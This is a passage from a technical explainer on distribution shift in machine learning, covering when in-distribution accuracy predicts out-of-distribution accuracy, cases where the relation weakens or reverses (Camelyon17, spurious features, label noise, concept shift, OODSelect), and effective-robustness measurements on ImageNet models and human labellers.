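The result applies only to the error rate. LeJeune and colleagues show that the logistic loss, which many classifiers minimize in training, need not rise and fall together ID and OOD, so the model with the lowest ID loss may not have the lowest OOD loss. Their theory so does not predict the loss curves that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in language models. When LeJeune and colleagues tested the theory on two collections of handwritten digits, each network architecture followed its own curve, and one, ResNet50, fitted the theory poorly.

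### Premises that real data may break

The Gaussian theorem depends most heavily on $\Delta$ being independent of the classifier. An adversary who knows the weights can shift the data against them, causing many errors with a shift that would be harmless in a random direction. Pretraining data can also break independence, but in a way that helps, if they contain examples that resemble the new distribution. Independence can fail without an adversary too, as with the cow on the beach, where the shift changes the feature that the network relies on. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves for a linear model that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can produce a large OOD error, and finds that the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy can turn negative.

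The assumption of high dimension is also weaker than the number of pixels suggests. LeJeune and colleagues found that 100 directions accounted for about 96% of the variance in an object detector's 512 features. If real shifts stay within a similarly small set of directions, the typical cosine is nearer 0.1 than 0.003, and whether the linear relation still holds depends on how large the shift is relative to the noise.

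No line on the probit scale can hold for every possible classifier. The model from the example has 99% ID and 94.8% OOD accuracy on a two-class task. Replacing a random half of its answers with coin tosses lowers these accuracies to 74.5% and 72.4%, whereas the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 67.8%. Miller and colleagues point out this construction, which is one reason they restrict their conjecture to models trained by ERM. Such a degraded model is useless in practice, but it shows that the line describes the models people train and not a limit on what a classifier can do.

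Miller and colleagues also concede that neither their model nor the earlier one based on difficulty can predict which real shifts will produce a line. Fog on CIFAR-10 images produces one, but not independent pixel noise. For now, the reliable way to find out is to collect labelled data from the new distribution and plot the models' accuracies.

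## Shifts where the line weakens, splits or reverses

In some plots of OOD against ID accuracy, the points scatter, different groups of models follow different lines, or models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. These patterns have different causes, and the cause determines whether higher ID accuracy is still worth pursuing.

### Tumour detectors at a new hospital

Camelyon17 was the clearest exception in the 2021 experiments that established accuracy on the line. The dataset contains microscope images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. In the WILDS version, the OOD patches come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and whose staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

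Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce it. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

Part of the scatter may come from the test set. A hospital can supply more than 100,000 patches, which would give a margin of error of less than half a percentage point if they were independent. But patches from the same slide look alike, so they may carry no more information than a much smaller number of independent images. An experiment on CIFAR-10 imitated this by replacing many different images with altered copies of a few. OOD accuracy varied much more when the test set was changed this way than when the training set was.

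The usual explanation for the rest is underspecification, which D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described in 2020. It means that many different models fit the training distribution equally well, and nothing in the data favours the ones that will also work elsewhere. Suppose that a detector can recognize tumours by the shape of the cell nuclei or by the colour of the stain, and that either feature gives 95% ID accuracy. At the new hospital, shape still gives 95% but colour gives only 50%. A detector that follows shape on a share $w$ of the patches and colour on the rest has

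$$\mathrm{acc}_D = 0.95, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{D'} = 0.50 + 0.45\,w$$

ID accuracy is the same for every $w$, but OOD accuracy ranges from 50% to 95% depending on $w$. Something other than the data, such as the network's random initialization, therefore determines $w$. More patches from the old hospitals wouldn't help, because both features predict equally well there. The developer needs other information, such as slides from hospitals with different stains.

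*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding by D'Amour's group that changing the random seed alone is enough to produce a range of OOD accuracies on Camelyon17. It also cites a similar result for the language model BERT. Copies that differed only in seed had similar ID accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their accuracy varied widely on a test set built to expose shortcuts. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, the shift has a random direction and so affects all classifiers almost equally.

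The relation can also look weak when a plot pools groups of models that each follow a clearer trend. On iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photos, the trend depended on pretraining and on the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. On CIFAR-10, networks trained only on ImageNet formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. Teney and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liang, Mao and colleagues, which compared accuracy between subpopulations and found a bent curve that fell for some models and rose for others.

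### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

In a large 2022 study, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on many datasets. They found rising lines, vertical bands, flat lines at low OOD accuracy and shapeless clouds, but no falling lines. Teney and colleagues, who had seen falling lines, suspected that the choice of models had kept them from appearing in the study.

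To test this, they took ten networks that the makers of WILDS had trained on Camelyon17 with different seeds. They froze everything except the last layer, then retrained that layer with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ERM classifiers. To cover a wider range, they also used a method that trains 24 classifiers together and pushes them to rely on different features. Write $h$ for the frozen features of an image and $g_i(h)$ for the largest output of classifier $i$. The method adds the following term to the usual loss, with a weight of 10:

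$$\sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Each gradient shows which features a classifier is sensitive to. The product is large when two classifiers are sensitive to the same features, so minimizing it makes them sensitive to different ones.

Among ERM classifiers built on the same frozen network, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. Their ID accuracies differed only slightly, and the trend was sometimes visible only on an enlarged plot, but it was obvious among the deliberately varied classifiers. In some groups, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

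Teney and colleagues then pooled the ten networks and replotted only the ERM classifiers trained for all ten passes. The falling trends disappeared, leaving the vertical band that Wenzel's group had reported for this dataset. Fixing the length of training had removed the variation that produced the trends, and pooling had mixed networks with very different OOD accuracy.

Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. If OOD accuracy peaks and then falls as ID accuracy rises, the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy lies beyond the peak. A researcher who keeps only that checkpoint from each run discards the models that traded some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy, and so cannot detect the trade-off. Teney and colleagues criticize one benchmark study on these grounds. The study reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but every method in it had been tuned for ID accuracy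 and reached 98% to 99%.

The group looked for the same pattern in five other datasets, using ordinary training methods and recording accuracy after every pass through the data.

| Dataset | Task | What differs in the OOD test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime paper abstracts | Assign one of 172 subject categories | Time period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell two classes of bird apart | Backgrounds swapped between classes | Inverse correlation |
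| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Score on the worst group | Clearer trade-off when fine-tuning the whole network |
| WildTime hospital records | Predict readmission | Time period | Mostly positive correlation |
| WildTime yearbook portraits | Classify as male or female | Time period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |

Teney and colleagues report inverse patterns, to some extent, in four of the five datasets. However, Waterbirds is synthetic, and the OOD score for both Waterbirds and CivilComments is worst-group accuracy, which can fall while average accuracy rises. The strongest evidence of an inverse correlation for average accuracy under a natural shift comes from Camelyon17 and the paper abstracts. This evidence shows that inverse correlations occur, but not how common they are.

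### How much a feature must change to do harm

Teney and colleagues also prove, for linear regression, that adding a spurious feature can lower ID error and raise OOD error. A small version of their model shows what this requires. Let $x$ be a stable feature and $z$ a spurious one, with

$$y = x + \varepsilon, \qquad z = y + \alpha\eta$$

where $x$, $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $\alpha$ sets how noisy $z$ is, and it changes between domains. A model that uses only $x$ predicts $y$ with a mean squared error of 1 everywhere. If $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ in training, the best linear predictor from both features is $0.2x + 0.8z$. Its error in a domain with noise $\alpha'$ is

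$$0.2^2 + 0.8^2\,\alpha'^2 = 0.04 + 0.64\,\alpha'^2$$

In the training domain this is 0.2, so the spurious feature removes four fifths of the error. If $\alpha'^2$ rises to 4 in a new domain, the error becomes 2.6, and the model would have done better without $z$.

The break-even point is $\alpha'^2 = 1.5$, six times the training value. Below it, $z$ is less reliable than in training but still worth using, so a model that ignores $z$ has the higher error in both domains and the correlation stays positive. A spurious feature therefore reverses the line only if its relation to the label weakens enough, a condition the theorem states as a sufficiently large change in the noise.

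### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Errors in the training labels can also reverse the line. Sanyal and colleagues labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below 5, flipped some of the labels, and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained small networks until they fitted every training label, including the flipped ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Across the networks, ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when few labels were flipped, but negatively correlated when more were.

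They repeated the test on satellite images, training more than 400 networks on a version of the FMoW dataset with an artificial link between region and label. With a label noise probability of 0.5, networks that fitted every training label showed an inverse correlation. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive for networks that saw the noisy labels but did not fit them all, because they stopped training early, had stronger regularization or were narrower. In these experiments, a spurious link did not reverse the line unless the networks had also memorized noisy labels.

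The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear classifier. The features that carry the real signal can't explain a wrong label, so the classifier has to memorize it using features irrelevant to the task (nuisance features). Small weights on many nuisance features may reduce ID accuracy only slightly, but they make the classifier vulnerable to any shift that changes those features.

Suppose that the classifier uses $m$ nuisance features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. A shift adds an independent random amount with spread $\sigma$ to each of them, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against the weights. Let $C$ be the largest score that the classifier gives to any example it labels positive. If $C \leq \tau\gamma m$, the shift changes the label of each such example with probability at least

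$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

When $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $C = 10$, the bound is zero with 50 nuisance features, so it guarantees nothing. It rises to 89% with 200 features and 99.8% with 400.

When some training labels are wrong, adding data can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. This happened in a simulation with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features. Larger training sets contained a greater number of wrong labels, and the classifiers came to rely on more of the nuisance features. Without label noise, both accuracies rose with the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, changing the amount of training data only moved networks along the line.

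The theorem depends heavily on $\gamma$. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a shift is very unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights and that a slight misalignment is enough. But if the shift has a random direction, $\gamma$ typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. This cancels the factor $m$ in the bound, so adding nuisance features no longer makes failure more certain. The result therefore requires a shift that consistently opposes the learned weights. In their simulation, the inverse correlation appeared when the shift was within 45° of the direction opposite to the weights, and it weakened as the angle grew.

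The evidence from real data is also limited, since Sanyal and colleagues added both the label noise and the spurious correlations themselves. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) likewise finds that label noise makes plain training rely more on spurious features. Methods that resist label noise helped in its synthetic experiments but did not necessarily outperform plain training on real benchmarks.

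### When the labelling rule changes

Under concept shift, the correct label for an input changes. With tabular data, for example, a lender might predict default from age, occupation and income, and the same values might indicate a safe borrower in one region and a risky one in another.

Suppose that there are two possible labels and that the correct one reverses for a share $r$ of the inputs. Let a model's ID accuracy be $a_r$ on those inputs and $a_s$ on the stable ones. Every answer on the reversed inputs that used to be right is now wrong, and the other way round, so

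$$\mathrm{acc}_D = (1-r)\,a_s + r\,a_r, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{D'} = (1-r)\,a_s + r\,(1-a_r)$$

With $r = 0.2$, a model with 80% ID accuracy on both the stable and the reversed inputs has 68% OOD accuracy. Raising its ID accuracy on the stable inputs to 90% adds 8 points to overall accuracy on both tests, giving 88% ID and 76% OOD. Raising its ID accuracy on the reversed inputs to 100% instead adds 4 points to overall ID accuracy, giving 84%, but lowers OOD accuracy by 4 points to 64%.

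If models improve evenly on all inputs, their raw accuracies still lie on a rising line, with slope $1 - 2r$. The correlation can therefore persist when the rule changes, even if better models do worse on a sizeable group of inputs.

### Reversed subsets in data that show the line

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for such groups. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table of results in which $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ classifies OOD example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise. A vector $s$ marks the chosen examples with 1 and the others with 0. If the subset has $S$ examples, the accuracy of model $i$ on it is

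$$\mathrm{acc}^s_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j$$

OODSelect looks for the subset of size $S$ on which the models' accuracies, on the probit scale, correlate most negatively with their ID accuracies. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathrm{acc}_{ID},\, \mathrm{acc}^s) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

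The penalty keeps the subset close to the required size. Different models were used to choose the examples, tune the method and measure the final correlation. The table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Models | OOD examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
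| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, photographs from four collections | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, camera traps | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS, tested on sketches | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

In the chest X-ray task, models trained on four collections of images decide whether an image from a fifth shows any of a set of conditions. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over the selected 55,000.

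Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on the selected images and accuracy on the rest, so the positive overall trend must come from the rest. If one model beats another by 5 points overall but loses by 2 points on the selected 77%, it must win by about 28 points on the remaining 23%. A hospital that relied on the overall trend would choose the model with the higher average accuracy, even though it would be less accurate on most of the images.

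These correlations are weaker than those in the earlier experiments. A correlation of 0.86 corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.74, compared with 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2. Salaudeen and colleagues count any correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line. Their results show that the trend can reverse in large subsets even when it is positive overall, but they don't show that this happens with the tightest lines.

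### Does a subset chosen for a negative correlation prove anything?

A search over tens of thousands of examples might find a negative correlation even in noise. The main safeguard is to measure the correlation on models that were not used to select the examples. It stayed negative on these new models, even when the two sets of models came from different architecture families, such as ResNets and vision transformers, although its strength changed. If the search had merely exploited chance errors of the models used for selection, the correlation should not have stayed negative. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few unusual models, led to the same conclusions.

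Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so the reversal does not come from using fewer examples. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so the method isn't simply collecting hard images. Choosing the examples farthest from the training data, as measured by the image model CLIP, did not reproduce the reversals either.

Salaudeen and colleagues add that a dataset need not contain a large subset where the correlation reverses, and results on the PACS sketches support this. The correlation was −0.33 on about 8% of the sketches, roughly zero on 60% and 0.81 on the full set. Although the search ran separately for each subset size, the selected subsets overlapped more than arbitrary ones would.

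This is convincing evidence that the reversals are real and extend to similar models, but weaker evidence that spurious features cause them, because inconsistent labels could have the same effect. If the new hospital uses "finding" differently, a model that has learned the old usage well will contradict the new labels more often. The share of images labelled "no finding" was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), so the subset doesn't favor one label, but it could still contain too many borderline images with either label.

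Attempts to describe the subsets had mixed results. In the chest X-rays, one category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed. For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked language and vision models to describe how the selected images differed from the rest. One description for VLCS, a collection of everyday scenes, was "x-ray or radiographic", and the team concluded that the approach was unreliable.

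Vision-language models, which had no task-specific training, showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected examples. This suggests the reversal depends partly on what models learn from the ID training set. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating these correlations as proof of robustness, since the models' training data may have included both test sets or neither.

In one version of the paper's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of aggregation. The NeurIPS version uses "can be" instead, which fits the variation between datasets better.

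### Are benchmarks that show the line misspecified?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) use the line to criticize the benchmarks themselves in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* These benchmarks are meant to test whether a model relies on spurious features, but they can do so only if relying on those features lowers accuracy on the new data. If every correlation in the training data remains useful, the model that uses them all will score highest, even if some are spurious.

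They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024) describes a closely related condition, that the non-causal correlation must reverse in the new data or its signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. The small regression model above behaves this way. When $\alpha'^2$ is between 0.25 and 1.5, the spurious feature has deteriorated, but a test would still favour the model that uses it.

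A benchmark with a strong positive line therefore doesn't meet the conditions, and Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call it misspecified. Most of the leading datasets they audited showed such a line. This is one possible explanation for why carefully tuned ERM matched the best specialized methods in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Ye and colleagues had already observed in *OoD-Bench* (2022) that much of the field's work used datasets dominated by diversity shift, where new domains bring new kinds of features, and gave less attention to changes in the correlation between features and labels.

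Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. In a collection of lung images, many that showed a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss untreated patients. If the images from a new hospital also come mostly from treated patients, the tube still predicts the label, so the test doesn't reveal the problem. The researchers recommend prioritizing benchmarks where the line doesn't appear, not relying on averages across datasets, and reconsidering how to select models. They also suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which correlations hold.

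The argument is sound for its stated purpose, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the word "misspecified" may suggest. A benchmark can have other purposes, such as predicting how a model will perform on next year's satellite images. That requires a representative sample of those images, whether or not any correlation reverses. Choosing only datasets without the line would make spurious features look more harmful than they usually are. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the view that correlations which hold in aggregate aren't spurious, but reply that such correlations can still harm particular groups, as when a recommendation system links occupation to gender.

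A shift that exposes spurious features removes the line, but the line can also be missing for other reasons. Independent pixel noise disrupts it on CIFAR-10, and the similarity of the test patches may contribute to the scatter on Camelyon17. The choice of models also matters. Teney and colleagues made a falling trend disappear by leaving out most of their checkpoints, so whether a dataset passes the test could depend on which models are included.

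OODSelect further complicates the criticism because it identifies large subsets of several benchmarks on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy, even though the line holds on each benchmark overall. Reporting accuracy on those subsets may be more useful than discarding the datasets.

### Does success on one new dataset carry over to another?

A model may also do better on new data than its ID accuracy predicts. If that reflected a general ability to handle change, the same model should exceed the prediction on other OOD test sets too. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tested this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) with two families of language models, OPT from 2022 and OLMo 2 from 2024. They used natural language inference, the task of judging how one sentence bears on another, such as whether the second follows from the first. They fine-tuned each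 model on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others at checkpoints throughout training.

Two OOD scores can rise together simply because the model is improving at the task. To remove this effect, the team fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts the score on test set $d$ from the ID score. The residual at checkpoint $t$ is the difference between the actual and the predicted score, and the partial correlation between two test sets is the correlation of their residuals:

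$$e^d_t = s^{d}_t - f^d(s^{\mathrm{ID}}_t), \qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2} = \mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1}, e^{d_2})$$

A positive partial correlation means that checkpoints which beat the prediction on one test set tend to beat it on the other. Boglioni and colleagues found no general pattern. The correlation for the same pair of test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and the correlations did not strengthen with model size.

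The ordinary accuracies of the largest models also show that a model can generalize well to one test set and poorly to another. After training on the dataset MNLI, OPT with 30 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 32 billion had similar ID accuracies of 89.0% and 87.4%. On SciTail, which draws on science questions, OPT scored 74.7% and OLMo 2 scored 53.7%. On PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with heavily overlapping words, OPT scored 48.6% and OLMo 2 scored 66.9%. Guessing would give 50% on either. Which model appears to generalize better therefore depends on the test set.

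The partial correlations are less reliable. Some models stayed near chance on some test sets, so their residuals there are mostly noise. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, and two scores that drift during training can correlate strongly in either direction by coincidence. Three training runs per setting offer limited protection against this. The study covers one task and no model above 32 billion parameters, and the team could not determine whether the test sets were in the models' pretraining data.

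## Effective robustness and the interventions that fail to produce it

When ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy, a new training method can raise OOD accuracy in two ways. It can make the model better at the task in general, which moves it along the line, or lift the model above the line. In 2020, Taori and colleagues introduced two measures that separate these effects and applied them to many of the robustness methods then available for image classifiers.

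### Two measures

Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the ID accuracy of a model $f$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its OOD accuracy. The baseline $\beta(x)$ is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy $x$. Taori and colleagues fitted this line to standard models only, meaning models trained on the usual training set without any technique intended to improve robustness. The effective robustness of a model is its distance above the baseline:

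$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose model A falls from 80% ID to 75% OOD, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. Model B has higher OOD accuracy, but it lost 14 points while model A lost 5. The size of the drop isn't a reliable measure of robustness either, because it varies among models on a single line. With the slope of 0.7 from the earlier example, the baseline is 72.2% for model A and 81.5% for model B, so effective robustness is 2.8 points for model A and −5.5 points for model B.

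Relative robustness is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention brings to the model it is applied to. If $f'$ is the model with the intervention and $f$ the same model without it, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

On this line, a standard model with 90% ID accuracy has 81.5% OOD accuracy. An intervention that turned it into model A would have a $\rho$ of 2.8 points but a $\tau$ of −6.5 points, because model A is above the line but less accurate on both test sets. An intervention that raised the ID accuracy to 95% and the OOD accuracy to 87.5% would have a $\tau$ of 6 points but a $\rho$ of zero, because any equally large improvement in ID accuracy would bring the same OOD gain.

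Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful robustness intervention to have positive values of both. This standard is sensible for research on robustness, but someone who is just choosing a model for the new data needs only a positive $\tau$.

### Testing 204 ImageNet models

The study evaluated 204 models under 213 test conditions. It lists 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on substantially more data. These figures add up to 194, not 204. The interventions included special data augmentation, architecture changes and adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to make it fail.

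Seven of the shifts were natural. Four were datasets collected differently from ImageNet: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes), and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two more used the same videos but counted a model as correct only if it was right on every one of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. For these two, ID accuracy was accuracy on the original frame. The seventh was ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified.

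On the four dataset shifts, the linear fit for standard models had an $R^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust. Few interventions raised a model above this line. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, which reaches 76% on ImageNet, the main exceptions were all trained on more data, and their gains on ImageNetV2 were small.

| Model | Additional training data | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
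|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt (several models) | 1 billion Instagram images | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 300 million images collected by Google | 1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.2 |

With this gain, EfficientNet-L2's accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 that the line predicted. Differences this small are hard to interpret because sampling error alone can move a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 by about 0.8 points either way. GoogLeNet, an ordinary network with 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, also had a $\rho$ of 1.0.

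The quantity of data alone did not explain the gains. Training on fewer classes, or on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet images, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. Changing the architecture also made little difference. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of gradually increasing image changes, gives a similar result for model size. Larger models had higher OOD accuracy, but their higher ID accuracy accounted for the improvement.

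Some interventions did work on particular shifts. Training a ResNet-50 on images with compression artefacts gave a $\rho$ of 5.4 and a $\tau$ of 6.3 on the single frames of YTBB-Robust. On ImageNet-R, an additional test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one adversarially trained model had a $\rho$ of 22.7 and a $\tau$ of 5.7. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave a $\rho$ of 11.2 there, but DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The study's negative conclusion is therefore that, as of 2020, no intervention except training on more data helped on several natural shifts, and more data did not always help.

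### Robustness to altered images is a poor substitute

Synthetic shifts are much easier to produce than natural ones, so it would be useful if a method's success on synthetic shifts predicted success on natural ones. Taori and colleagues computed each non-standard model's effective robustness to 38 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, and to adversarial attacks. They then correlated these values with effective robustness on the natural shifts.

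| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

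According to the study's summary, synthetic robustness is at most a weak predictor of natural robustness. That is accurate for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but it understates the relationship for the video shifts, particularly those scored on the worst frame.

Without a control for ID accuracy, two kinds of robustness can look much more closely related than they are. Taori and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Gu and colleagues, which found correlations near 0.95 between performance on video and performance on images with altered colours. A more accurate model tends to do better on both, so the two scores rise together even if neither kind of robustness contributes to the other. When Taori and colleagues controlled for ID accuracy in their own data, they found correlations from about 0.1 to 0.5. The two studies also prepared their videos differently, so the control may not account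 for the whole difference.

Even when two kinds of robustness are correlated, training for one doesn't necessarily produce the other. One network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point when tested on such images, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video, the saturation-trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, the 2022 study described earlier, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from more than 31,000 networks and 172 pairs of datasets. ID error was the best single-dataset predictor of OOD error. Once they adjusted for it, accuracy on corrupted images and resistance to attacks added little to the prediction. Accuracy on other natural OOD datasets for the same task was more informative, which suggests testing on several real shifts where labelled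 data exist.

### Adversarial training on video frames

Adversarially trained networks show why one measure isn't enough. Their average $\rho$ on the worst-frame tests was 6.7 points for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 for YTBB-Robust. This is plausible because adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small input changes, and neighbouring frames differ only slightly.

Adversarial training also lowers overall accuracy. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 62.4% on ImageNet, about 14 points less than the ordinary version. Among the ResNet-50 variants, which can be compared directly, average $\tau$ was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The robust networks lost less accuracy between the original frame and the worst one than their ID accuracy predicted, but on average the ordinary ResNet-50 was still more accurate on the worst frame.

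Among the models trained on more data, only EfficientNet-L2 combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Its $\rho$ was 2.4 on the first and 7.4 on the second.

### People on the same images

If the drop on ImageNetV2 came only from harder images, people should lose accuracy too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this by having five of its co-authors each label a mix of 1,000 images from the original test set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2. The labellers had trained on other ImageNet images and could consult 100 example images per class and a written guide to the finer distinctions. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label.

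| Labeller | Original | ImageNetV2 | Gap (points) | Gap on quickly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| EfficientNet-B8 (AdvProp) | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| ResNeXt (1 billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 | −0.6 |
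| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Person D and the ResNeXt model were almost equally accurate on the original images, but D was 5.2 points more accurate on the new ones. With 1,000 images per set, each person's gap is uncertain by about two points either way, which is still much less than the models' gaps. Three of the five people had seen the test images while reviewing labels, then did not look at them for six months before training. The other two, D and E, had never seen them, and their gaps were just as small.

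This can be reconciled with the finding by Engstrom and colleagues that crowd workers recognize the new images less readily. The new images may take more care to label but still be possible to label correctly. The last column of the table offers a partial check. It covers only images with a median labelling time of at most a minute, and the models' gaps there are smaller but don't disappear. So difficulty probably contributes to the drop, but the human results show that it doesn't make the drop unavoidable.

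The relabelling by Anzaku and colleagues is more favourable to models, since 78 of their networks had a gap of less than one point when any valid label counted as correct. But Shankar's team reviewed both test sets in the same way, which avoids the problem of separate annotation efforts. The Shankar comparison is also older, so some of the difference between the two results may reflect better networks in the later study.

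People have seen cups and dogs in many settings, so their results show that equal accuracy is achievable, but not that a network could achieve it with ImageNet's training images alone.

### How the baseline changes the score

Effective robustness is measured accuracy minus predicted accuracy, so any error in the prediction affects the score. When a pair of datasets shows no clear linear trend, as with many of the pairs Wenzel and colleagues tested, $\beta$ has little meaning.

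The line also bends on ImageNet-A. This dataset contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line would fit poorly on both sides of the bend, so Taori and colleagues used two.

Different kinds of model may need different baseline lines. In *Models Out Of Line* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted separate lines to three architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and found that they did not always coincide. Without data augmentation in training, two older designs were more robust than a ResNet with the same ID accuracy on several corruptions that affect fine detail. If the baseline were fitted only to ResNets, any intervention tested on the older designs would appear to add robustness that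 the architecture already had.

The scale matters whenever a new model is more accurate than those used for the fit. Suppose the baseline is fitted to two models, with ID accuracies of 60% and 80% and OOD accuracies of 57.0% and 72.2%, and a new model has 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy. The new model's predicted OOD accuracy depends on the scale used to draw the line.

| Scale | Predicted OOD accuracy | $\rho$ (points) |
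|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 83.6% | 3.9 |
| Probit | 87.5% | 0.0 |
| Logit | 88.3% | −0.8 |

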